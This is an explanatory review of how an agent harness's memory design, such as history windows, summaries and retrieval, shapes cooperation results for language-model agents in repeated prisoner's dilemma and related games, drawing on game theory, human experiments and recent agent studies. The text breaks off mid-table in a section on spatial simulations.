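# How memory design shapes cooperation results for language-model agents

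## What a language-model agent remembers, and who decides

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. A language-model agent combines a model with an ordinary program that describes a situation to it in words and carries out the action named in its answer. In recent years, researchers have put these agents into the games that economists use to study cooperation between people. They record how often the agents cooperate, what they do after a partner cheats them, and whether they ever go back to cooperating.

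A language-model agent can only hold a past defection against its partner if some record of that defection reaches the model, which depends on the surrounding program. The agent's memory design is the set of rules by which the program selects, stores, rewrites and returns past events. Yet reports of cooperation results tend to describe the model's character. For example, *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier finding that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, is "less tolerant and more rigid" in its decisions. The survey groups research on the agents themselves under preference, belief, reasoning and the interaction of those three, with no separate heading for memory.

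### Why nothing carries over between calls

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training fixes. When a program calls the model, the computer runs the input text through those weights and returns an answer. The call doesn't change the weights, so the next call starts from the same ones. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless and tells developers to send the full conversation with every call. OpenAI's guide to conversation state calls each text generation request "independent and stateless".

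A chat that feels continuous is therefore a text that keeps growing. The third request contains the first two exchanges because the program put them there. Anthropic adds that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, since a developer may write them. In a cooperation experiment, then, the model has only the record to go on, and the record may be false. In *The Memory Curse*, a study of repeated games between agents, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed agents 80 rounds of history, of which only the two most recent were real. The other 78 were invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, compared with the same agents reading the 80 rounds that had really happened.

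Companies now offer to store conversations for developers. OpenAI can store a conversation as a lasting object, and Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread until five minutes after its last request. The model still works from the text, whoever stores it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input, even when the developer sends only the newest message. Google's *Manage application history* has the application store the exchange and select the relevant part for each call, because long conversations do not always fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at one call.

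### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Most of the experiments use a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, an introduction to the contest between strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

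| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. So defecting is better whatever the partner does, and two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 a round, which is still less than the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

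In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can use the current move to reward or punish the partner's earlier moves, and so induce cooperation later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two strategies will serve as reference points. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It was the most successful strategy in Axelrod's tournaments, according to Player's *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then always defects; the online notes *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* call it "mutually assured destruction".

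Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are usually compared by severity, but they also differ in what an agent must remember to play them. Tit-for-tat requires only the last round, while grim trigger requires the agent to remember for the whole game whether its partner has ever defected.

### One round, step by step

Liu and colleagues print the full prompt their agents received, so we can follow one agent closely. Two agents running the same model play each other. A0 means cooperate and A1 means defect. Suppose our agent cooperates in round 12 and its partner defects.

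After each round, the program works out the payoffs from both moves and records a line such as "R12: You=A0, P2=A1", followed by an arrow and the agent's payoff. Before round 13, it selects only the most recent k lines. This number k is the history window, which Liu and colleagues call history length; they tried nine values from 0 to 80. The program then builds a prompt that gives the agent its player number, the current round number, the number of past rounds it can see, and the rules. The prompt also states that another round will follow with 99% probability and that the goal is the highest total payoff in the long run. The k lines of history come next, followed by an instruction to think briefly and finish with an action in a fixed format. The model writes some reasoning and an action, such as A1. The program extracts the action, pairs it with the partner's move, assigns both payoffs,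 and repeats the process.

The template leaves out the model's reasoning from earlier rounds. In round 14 the model can read that it defected in round 13, but not why. It may have planned to defect once as a warning and then cooperate again immediately, but it now has to infer a plan from the moves alone. With k = 5, the program also drops the defection itself when it builds the prompt for round 19, though later moves made in response to it may still be in the window.

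There is good evidence that choices like these can matter a great deal, though the clearest case comes from puzzles rather than cooperation. Engineers call the software around a model a harness. It determines which tools the model has and what carries over between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing how a harness handled memory in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them, the score rose to 38.3%.

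OpenAI sells the interface with these settings, so it has an interest in the higher figure. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found a gap. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep, and 98.6% when the harness preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations. Both runs used maximum reasoning effort. Each of the two comparisons, OpenAI's and ARC Prize's, changes two memory rules at once, so neither shows which rule raised the scores. The puzzles also have no partner to forgive or punish, so the results don't indicate whether a given memory design would increase or reduce cooperation. Still, the same weights can appear to be a weak player or a strong one depending on what the program passes back to the model.

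### The parts of a memory design

The agent in *The Memory Curse* has about the simplest memory possible, a window over an exact record, but many agents have more. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of simulated societies, describes the common pattern, in which each agent is a separate session with a model, surrounded by modules for memory, reflection or summarization, planning and communication. These modules are often prompts chained together, with an outside retrieval system supplying the lasting context. The table lists the parts that affect cooperation and shows what happens to the round 12 defection in each. The outcomes in the last column are invented.

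| Part | What the rule covers | What could become of the defection in round 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History window (k) | The number of most recent rounds that the agent sees | With k = 5, it is absent from round 18 on |
| Record format | The wording and layout of each stored event | "P2=A1", or "Player 2 betrayed you" |
| Deletion and decay | When a stored memory disappears, or loses weight as it ages | By round 30 it counts half as much as a fresh event |
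| Retrieval | Which few stored memories go into the prompt, usually by some score | It returns in round 60, when a similar situation comes up |
| Summarization | When a shorter text, usually the model's own, replaces the detailed record | "Player 2 has mostly cooperated" |
| Reflection | When the model writes general conclusions from its memories and stores them as new ones | "Player 2 is not trustworthy" |

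An agent has verbatim recall if it gets an exact record of past rounds. Liu and colleagues write that artificial agents in general, unlike people, process verbatim transcripts "without any natural degradation". This is true of the agents in their experiment because the program gave them an exact record. A different program could give the same model a fading record, a one-line summary, or nothing.

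In a laboratory game, the experimenter usually decides what the agent remembers, and may have picked k for cost or convenience. When a company stores the conversations, the company partly decides, since its software may condense the text once it grows long. When the harness lets the model keep its own notes, as ARC Prize's standard harness does, the model's output becomes part of its memory.

### Model, memory and game

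A little notation keeps these apart. Let h be the true history, meaning every move that both players have made so far. Let M be the memory design, so that M(h) is the text about the past that actually reaches the model. Let θ (theta) be the model's weights. In each round the program draws the agent's action a from the probabilities that the model assigns after reading M(h):

a ~ P( · | M(h); θ )

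The true history enters this expression only through M, so the agent has to treat two histories that produce the same text alike, apart from the chance in the draw. For example, an agent with k = 5 cannot distinguish between two partners who have both cooperated for the last five rounds, even if one defected thirty rounds ago and the other never has.

We can therefore write the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents chose the cooperative action, as C(θ, M, G), where G covers the game's payoffs, its length, the wording of its rules and the partner. The results of Liu and colleagues show that all three variables matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1% of decisions with k = 2 and 20.6% with k = 80, averaged over three runs, though the runs at k = 80 differed widely. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, cooperated every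 time at both settings. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also cooperated every time at k = 80, but with the same window it cooperated in only 4.0% of decisions in a public goods game, where three players each decide whether to put a point into a shared pool.

The terms in the formula are not fully separate. If the model writes its own summaries, M contains calls to θ, so swapping the model changes the memory as well as the decision. If an agent plays a copy of itself, as in *The Memory Curse*, lengthening its window also lengthens its partner's. The history h also depends on M, because every action that M influences becomes part of the history that M handles next.

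When a study calls a model forgiving or vengeful, the notation still lets us ask how much of that behavior comes from θ and how much from M.

A hypothetical model defects if the record it sees shows any defection by its partner, and otherwise cooperates. It plays 20 rounds against a scripted partner that defects only in round 4. With the full record, the agent cooperates through round 4 and defects in the remaining 16 rounds, a strategy called grim trigger, so its cooperation rate is 20%. If it sees only the last three rounds (k = 3), it defects in rounds 5, 6 and 7, while the partner's defection is still visible, then cooperates again from round 8 and finishes at 85%. A researcher using the full record would report that the model never cooperates again after a defection, and one using k = 3 would report that it retaliates briefly and then resumes cooperating. Each description fits the agent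 tested, but both agents use the same model weights.

Results depend on θ as well as M. A second model that plays tit-for-tat in the same seat defects only in round 5 under either memory design, for a rate of 95%. The two models differ because of θ, but the difference is visible only under some memory designs. With k = 1, both models read a single past round and defect exactly when the partner has just defected, so both score 95%. An experiment that used only that window could not tell them apart, regardless of the partner or the number of rounds.

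## What game theory and human experiments say about memory and cooperation

With a memory window of one round, the two hypothetical models above look the same, but remembering one round can be enough to keep two players cooperating. Game theorists explained why long before language models existed, and psychologists have since tested how people cooperate when they can remember only a little.

### Why cooperation needs a past

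A player with no memory can only use an unconditional strategy, such as always defecting or cooperating with a fixed probability, as *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022) explains. The partner's best reply is to defect every time, because nothing the partner does now will change what the player does later. A player with memory can threaten to defect in the next round if the partner defects in this one.

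The threat deters defection only if another round is likely enough. Take the payoffs from the table above (3, 5, 1 and 0) and suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ (delta). Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, so expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. At the 99% continuation probability that Liu and colleagues gave their agents, a player with these payoffs would expect 300 points from cooperating and 104 from defecting. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) varied the continuation probability in an experiment whose participants knew they were playing against robots that used grim trigger.

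The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if the game is likely enough to continue, players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than they could guarantee for themselves. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In our table, a player can guarantee 1 by always defecting, so steady cooperation at 3 each qualifies, as does taking turns defecting, which averages 2.5 each. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate but doesn't predict whether they will.

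In the classical theory, players need to observe the past, but some of the strategies that sustain cooperation use very little of it. Liu and colleagues describe the theory as relying on "expansive interaction histories", which does not fit these strategies.

### One round is often enough

Tit-for-tat needs to remember only the last round. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, defecting once brings no gain when 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. Defecting forever brings no gain when δ ≥ 1/2. So if the game has at least a two-in-three chance of continuing, a player who remembers one round can make cooperation the partner's best reply.

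A player that sees its own moves as well as its partner's can play grim trigger by remembering only the last round. It defects whenever either player defected in that round, so once the partner defects, the player's own defections keep it defecting for the rest of the game. A player that sees only its partner's moves has to remember the whole game. The agents in *The Memory Curse* see both players' moves, so they could play grim trigger even with k = 1.

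A memory-one strategy depends only on the moves in the previous round. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* describes each one by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of those moves. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved a result that seems to make longer memory pointless. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) explains that if your partner ignores part of the shared history, you gain nothing by considering that part. Against a partner who considers only the previous round, you can do as well with that round alone as with the full transcript.

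This result is about the best payoff available against a partner whose strategy stays fixed. It doesn't imply that an agent will behave the same way with a short window as with a long one.

### What longer memories add

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two players are using it and one defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. A player using tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, which avoids this cycle but requires remembering two rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that people in games with errors often use earlier rounds to interpret the latest defection.

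Strategies with longer memories are hard to study because there are so many of them. There are 16 deterministic strategies that use one round of memory and 65,536 that use two. Glynatsi and colleagues narrowed the search to strategies that respond only to the other player's recent moves. Among these, they looked for "partner strategies", which never defect first and against which the other player can do no better than always cooperate. Such strategies exist for every memory length.

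Their clearest formula covers players who simply count defections. It applies to a simplified prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, in which cooperating costs you c and gives your partner a larger benefit b. If the partner has defected in d of the last k rounds, the player's probability of cooperating must be at most

1 − (d/k) × (c/b)

and it must be exactly 1 when d is zero. Suppose the benefit is twice the cost. After a single defection, a player with k = 1 may cooperate with a probability of at most 50%, while a player with k = 10 may go as high as 95%. Both deter cheating equally well. The cheat saves c once, then loses half of b in one round or a twentieth of b in each of ten rounds, and either loss comes to exactly c. The longer window lets a player respond so mildly that an accident does little harm, and cheating still doesn't pay.

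Glynatsi and colleagues tested whether such strategies would spread by simulating a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever earned more, with new random strategies appearing occasionally. Cooperation rose as memory grew from one round to three, but much less among players who only counted defections. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists a 2017 paper by Christian Hilbe and colleagues among studies that also predict more cooperation with longer memory.

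Other models give the opposite result. Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel, in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, modelled players on a network who also learned from their neighbours' experience, and found a case in which societies with very limited memory cooperated more. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, review the theoretical literature and find mixed results. In some studies longer memory helps cooperation, in others it traps players in cycles of punishment, and in others cooperation peaks at an intermediate memory length. In still others, whether longer memory helps or hurts depends on the temptation to defect or on who meets whom. Hishiki and colleagues know of no explanation that covers all of these results.

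Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "memory." In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024), perfect memory raises cooperation, but players remember payoffs rather than a partner's moves. Even when memory is a list of moves, models differ in the rules players use to interpret it, and this difference alone can reverse the effect of a longer memory.

### One window, two rules

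This example compares two invented rules for players who defect by accident 1% of the time when they mean to cooperate. Under Rule A, a player defects if either player has defected in the last k rounds. Under Rule B, a player defects if the partner has defected in at least 20% of the last k rounds. Under both rules, the player otherwise cooperates.

| History window (k) | Chance that k rounds pass with no slip by either player | Partner defections that trigger Rule B | Rounds until Rule B forgives a reformed partner |
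| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96% | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 82% | 2 | 9 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 | 65 |

When two players both follow Rule A, the chance that a window of k rounds contains no slip is 0.99^(2k), since either player can slip in each round. Players with short windows cooperate hardly more than players with long ones, although the second column might suggest a large difference. After the first slip, both players defect in the next round, and those defections enter the window before the slip has left it. Each round of defections then leads to another, whether the window holds 2 rounds or 80. The first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and cooperation ends there for any k of 1 or more. Even if accidents could also turn an intended defection into cooperation, a pair with k = 2 would need four of them in two rounds to clear the window, a chance of one in 100 million.

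The hypothetical model in the previous section did return to cooperation with k = 3, but it ignored its own moves and its scripted partner had stopped defecting. A player using Rule A in the same position would never have returned to cooperation, because its own retaliation would have kept it defecting.

Under Rule B, the effect of a single slip depends heavily on the window length, k. With k = 2, one slip is half the record and triggers retaliation, and two players using the rule end up defecting permanently. With k = 10 or k = 80, one slip stays below the threshold and play continues as before.

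But a long window also delays forgiveness. Suppose a partner cooperates for 60 rounds, defects for 20, and then cooperates from then on. With k = 10, all ten visible rounds are defections when the partner reforms, and the count falls below two after nine cooperative rounds. With k = 80, the count starts at 20 and must fall to 15. That takes 65 cooperative rounds, because the oldest defection doesn't leave the window until the 61st.

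Tolerance can also be exploited. With k = 10, a partner could defect in every tenth round and never face retaliation. Rule B therefore fails the condition that Glynatsi and colleagues derived, which requires that even the first defection leave the defector worse off.

So a longer window makes almost no difference under Rule A. Under Rule B, it protects cooperation from accidents but delays reconciliation. Whether Rule B players cooperate more with k = 10 or k = 80 depends on whether their partners mostly make mistakes or go through long bad spells.

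### People with a window of zero to four rounds

Ma and colleagues ran the human experiment that most resembles giving an agent a history window. They put 368 students into 46 groups of eight and had them play a prisoner's dilemma for at least 150 rounds, with a new anonymous partner from the group each round. The screen showed the last L rounds that the two had played against each other, with L fixed at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for each session. Since the students couldn't tell who their partner was, the screen was their only information about that partner's past play, much as a language-model agent has only its prompt.

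Cooperation started at about 50% in every session. It fell to about 10% with no history and eventually rose above 50% with any history. Over the last 70 rounds analysed, cooperation was highest with two rounds of history, at about 60%. This was significantly higher than with zero or four rounds, but not significantly higher than with one or three. The evidence that some memory increases cooperation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that two rounds is the best amount.

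Most of the students, 70 to 80%, behaved like conditional cooperators, whom Ma and colleagues define as players who cooperate when their partner has cooperated in more than half of the visible rounds. This is close to Rule B with a higher threshold. The researchers explain the peak by two opposing effects. First, students were less likely to defect after unbroken cooperation when they could see more rounds of it. In the fitted model, the chance of defecting was 30% with one round visible and below 1% with four. Second, past defections influenced students more than past cooperation did, and this difference grew with the length of the record. When the visible record contained only defections, students who saw one round were significantly more likely to try cooperating again than those who saw two to four.

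### People whose memory is busy or overloaded

Other experiments have made people rely on their own memory while interfering with it. In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Milinski and Wedekind, 1998), some participants played a card-matching game alongside the prisoner's dilemma. After each move, they turned over two of 32 cards to look for identical pairs. Participants without the card game seemed to use a strategy based on two rounds of memory, while those with it used a simpler one, like tit-for-tat.

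Soutschek and Schubert (2015), in *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma*, object that the card game requires players to hold many cards in mind, replace old information with new, and handle two tasks, all at once. To separate these demands, they had 19 volunteers play against a computer that copied the volunteer's previous move 80% of the time. Between rounds, a letter appeared on the screen. When volunteers only had to watch for one fixed letter, they still cooperated more after the computer cooperated than after it defected. When they had to compare each letter with the one before, which meant updating their memory every round, that difference disappeared.

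In a second experiment, 15 volunteers held either one or six digits in mind while they played. They cooperated 74% of the time after their partner cooperated and 54% after their partner defected, and the number of digits made no significant difference. With so few volunteers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The first experiment is more informative because it shows that people can see their partner's last move and still fail to act on it if they lack the capacity to update.

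Studies of general mental load have produced conflicting results, even when the same researchers ran them. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, reported no effect on cooperation. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, had one group classify tones continuously, and that group cooperated and punished less.

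People also forget what their partners did when nothing distracts them. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) showed 216 participants the faces and names of a series of partners, each of whom either cooperated or defected, and later paid participants for recalling each partner's last action. Participants got 9.5% of answers wrong with 5 partners, 22.5% with 10 and 24.0% with 15, where guessing would give 50%. Meeting even one other partner before recall doubled the errors. Participants forgot cooperation and defection about equally often. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (2011) also finds no special memory for cheats. People remembered whichever type of partner was rarer.

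Stevens and colleagues then built these errors into a simulation of 99 players using nine strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defecting. Higher-earning strategies spread over the generations. With the error rates from the larger groups, always defecting took over in about 83% of runs and grim trigger in the other 17%, and players cooperated in 6.2% of interactions. With the lower error rates from the five-partner groups, cooperation reached 12.8%. The researchers conclude that people with many partners probably don't use tit-for-tat, because they couldn't remember enough to do so. They acknowledge that the result depends on which strategies they included.

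*A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In larger groups, its participants cooperated more and responded less to what each partner had done. In the best-fitting model, both changes resulted from forgetting, and the memory of a partner's choice was almost gone after about ten trials. That model fitted only slightly better than a rival, so the evidence for forgetting is weaker than the evidence for the changes in behaviour.

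The two studies can both be right because they treat forgetting differently. In the simulation by Stevens and colleagues, a player who forgets a partner's action remembers the opposite of what happened, and so may punish a loyal partner for cheating. People whose memory of a partner simply fades have no particular reason to punish anyone, and their behaviour depends on how they treat strangers. Fading memory can still do harm. In the simulations of *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2018), players who forgot a partner's last action fell back on a default behaviour, and tit-for-tat lost its dominance as soon as recall became imperfect. Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018) argue in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting* that people lose less by forgetting if they mostly interact with a few familiar partners.

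### What to expect from artificial agents

This work most safely predicts that agents with no record of past rounds will cooperate little and that a record of one or two rounds will help a lot. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern in several models. But Hishiki and colleagues found the reverse with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose cooperation rate fell from 90% with no history to 8% with three rounds. A model can already tend to cooperate without any threat of retaliation, and the first effect of adding a record can then be to give it reasons to stop.

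The theory predicts no single direction of effect for longer windows, because the effect depends on how the model reads the record. An experimenter could test this by scripting one partner to defect once and another to defect for a long spell and then reform, each with several values of k. An agent that reads its record as in Rule A would keep defecting in every case, since its own retaliation stays in view. When k is large, an agent closer to Rule B would ignore the single defection but take longer to resume cooperating with the reformed partner.

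The findings on forgetting apply less directly to an agent with verbatim recall, whose record of past moves contains no errors. They are more relevant when a summary misrepresents the past, for example by describing a partner who defected once as unreliable. A short window is more like fading, because old moves disappear without being replaced by false ones.

Liu and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues for the finding that an "excessively long memory" makes people cooperate less, and compare this with the behaviour of their own agents. But no student in that experiment saw more than four rounds with the same partner. The drop in cooperation from two rounds to four is evidence that more history can reduce cooperation, and the asymmetry between good and bad memories is a plausible reason. The experiment did not test whether people given 80 rounds would hold on to old grievances or forgive one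 defection among 79 acts of cooperation.

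## How many past rounds the agent sees

Ma and colleagues tested students who saw at most four rounds with the same partner. Liu and colleagues showed language-model agents up to 80 rounds and found that most cooperated less as the window grew, a decline they call the "memory curse". This is the main evidence that a longer history window can damage cooperation between agents, but its strength depends on which games the agents played, what counted as cooperation and how long the games lasted.

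### Seven models in four games

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, running each combination of model, game and window three times. All agents in a game used the same model and window.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 300 and the other got nothing. In the public goods game, the program multiplied the shared pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the three players. Each point a player contributed returned only half a point to that player, but each player ended up with 1.5 points if everyone contributed and 1 if nobody did.

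In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both received the lower claim, and if the claims differed, the lower claimant gained 2 extra points and the higher claimant lost 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. In the trust game, mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points and mutual defection gave each 4. One player could get 20 by defecting against a cooperator, who then got nothing. The other player would get only 6 by defecting against a cooperator, so under the printed payoffs only one of the two could gain by doing so.

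The table shows the cooperation rate in percent at k = 2 and at k = 80. A dagger marks the ten combinations that the researchers classify as immune to the decline.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100† | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100† | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
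| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100† | 100 → 100† | 100 → 100† | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100† | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100† | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100† | 99 → 98† | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98† |

Cooperation fell in the other 18 of the 28 combinations, and by more than half in 11 of those. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell by only three points, and it had been slightly higher with five rounds in view than with two. The game mattered as much as the model, as the row for GPT-OSS-120B shows.

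### When the record contains nothing to forgive

In all ten immune combinations, cooperation was about as high at k = 80 as at k = 2. Liu and colleagues write that these combinations stayed at 95% or more for every window, but their own figures don't quite match this. Nine of the ten were below 95% at k = 0. Llama-4-Scout claimed the full 5 points in only 0.4% of decisions at k = 1 in the traveler's dilemma, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90.2% at k = 10 in the trust game.

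Five of them are prisoner's dilemmas in which the agents cooperated in nearly every decision, at every window from 1 to 80. With k = 80, these agents were reading 80 rounds of mutual cooperation. The results therefore show that a long record of cooperation does no harm, but not whether the agents would have forgiven a defection, because there were almost no defections to forgive. Calling these five models "immune" is too strong, since each cooperated much less with a long window in at least one other game, where defections did occur. A fairer test would put a defection into each model's record and then vary the window.

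The way the researchers count cooperation also makes one of the declines look worse than it was. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 89% to 8% in the traveler's dilemma, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The bonus and the penalty in that game cancel out, so a pair's average payoff equals the lower of its two claims. The agents had mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4. GPT-OSS-20B, however, did fall nearly to the minimum claim, with its agents averaging 2.17 points at k = 80.

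### Where the fall happens

Comparing only k = 2 with k = 80 doesn't show where the change occurs. Here are four of the declining combinations across all nine windows, again in percent.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 85 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 99 | 58 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
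| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 33 | 46 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 66 | 100 | 75 | 71 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 50 |

The number of visible past rounds at which cooperation fell varied by model. GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its cooperation between three and five rounds, so a study that compared only 10 visible rounds with 80 would have found almost no effect for this model. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation held up until five rounds and collapsed between five and twenty. Llama-3.3-70B's dropped when the history grew from one round to two, and again after twenty. Mistral-7B's declined gradually as the history grew.

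Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to occasional defections, which set off retaliation and, when the window is long, stay in the prompt for many rounds. A small calculation shows why this could cause a sudden drop in cooperation, and why the drop could come at different window lengths for different models. Under Rule A from the previous section, a player defects if either player has defected in the last k rounds. In a softer version, each player still cooperates with some fixed probability while a defection is in view. The pair returns to full cooperation only after both players cooperate for k rounds in a row, which pushes the last defection out of the window. The table gives the average number of rounds this takes.

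| History window (k) | Each player still cooperates 50% of the time | Each player still cooperates 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,364 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.4 million | 38 |
| 20 | over a trillion | 351 |

In a game of 500 rounds, the less forgiving pair recovers easily with k = 2 but usually doesn't recover with k = 5. The more forgiving pair recovers quickly with k = 10 and can still recover with k = 20, but with k = 40 it would need about 24,000 rounds. Once recovery takes longer than the game, lengthening the window changes little. The GPT-OSS-20B row roughly follows this pattern. Real models don't follow a rule this simple, and nobody has fitted it to their play, but it shows that cooperation can drop steeply without the model becoming more hostile at a particular window length. The model may respond to a visible defection in the same way at every length, but need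 more rounds before the defection leaves the window.

The results at k = 1 are erratic, probably for a reason other than memory. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed in 0% of decisions when it saw one past round and 74% when it saw two, while Mistral-7B went from 100% to 75%. Agents that copy one another and see only one round will repeat whatever they did at the start, so a rate of 0% or 100% may reflect the opening moves more than any effect of memory.

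### One hundred rounds or five hundred

If games continued after each round with the 99% probability stated in the prompt, they would last 100 rounds on average. About 45% would reach round 81, when an 80-round window first fills, and about 0.7% would reach round 500. Liu and colleagues describe this stopping rule in their methods, with a maximum of 500 rounds.

The 99% chance most likely existed only in the prompt, because the rest of the paper suggests that every game ran for 500 rounds. The introduction describes interactions of 500 rounds, the appendix reports runs "of 500 rounds each", and one of the quoted pieces of reasoning comes from round 500. The reported total of 378,000 reasoning texts also equals the product of seven models, four games, nine windows, three runs and 500 rounds.

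The length of the games doesn't invalidate the comparison between windows, since the agents couldn't know when the game would end, but it does affect the size of the decline. Suppose a pair cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for good. Its cooperation rate is 50% in a game of 100 rounds and 10% in a game of 500. In long games, the cooperation rate therefore mostly reflects whatever state the agents settle into.

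To correct for this, one can use the payoffs in Liu and colleagues' appendix that count each round 1% less than the one before, which matches what the agents had been told about the game. For GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game, the average payoff falls from 9.8 at k = 2 to 4.8 at k = 80 without this weighting, and from 9.9 to 6.0 with it. The decline is large by either measure, but it is smaller when early rounds count for more, which suggests that the agents cooperated at first and then did so less as the game went on.

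### Three runs per setting

With only three runs per setting, some averages may be far from the result of any single run. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in an average of 34% of decisions in the traveler's dilemma at k = 40, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those numbers fit one run with almost complete cooperation and two with almost none.

A small spread between runs doesn't guarantee that a result will repeat. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 5.2% (±0.4) of decisions in the public goods game at k = 80. Their baseline table for a further experiment gives 21.2% (±22.3) for the same setting, so at least one run in that set must have gone very differently.

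The general decline is still hard to attribute to chance, because neighbouring window sizes act as repetitions of each other. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B contributed in 75% and 77% of decisions at k = 2 and k = 3, and then in 50%, 23%, 13%, 7% and 4% as the window grew to 80. These figures come from 21 separate runs, which agree well. The traveler's dilemma results are much less orderly: the same model scored 78% at k = 5, 100% at k = 10 and 67% at k = 20.

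### A window of zero that still shows the present

Hishiki and colleagues tested much shorter windows and found a steeper fall in one of their two models. Their main simulation had 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with assigned scores for five personality traits. The agents moved around a square plane where distance represented social distance. In each of 500 steps, an agent made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all neighbours within 50 units, and chose where to move next. The window set how many past encounters with each neighbour appeared in the prompt, and the researchers ran ten trials for each window length.

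| Window | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbours | What the agents did |
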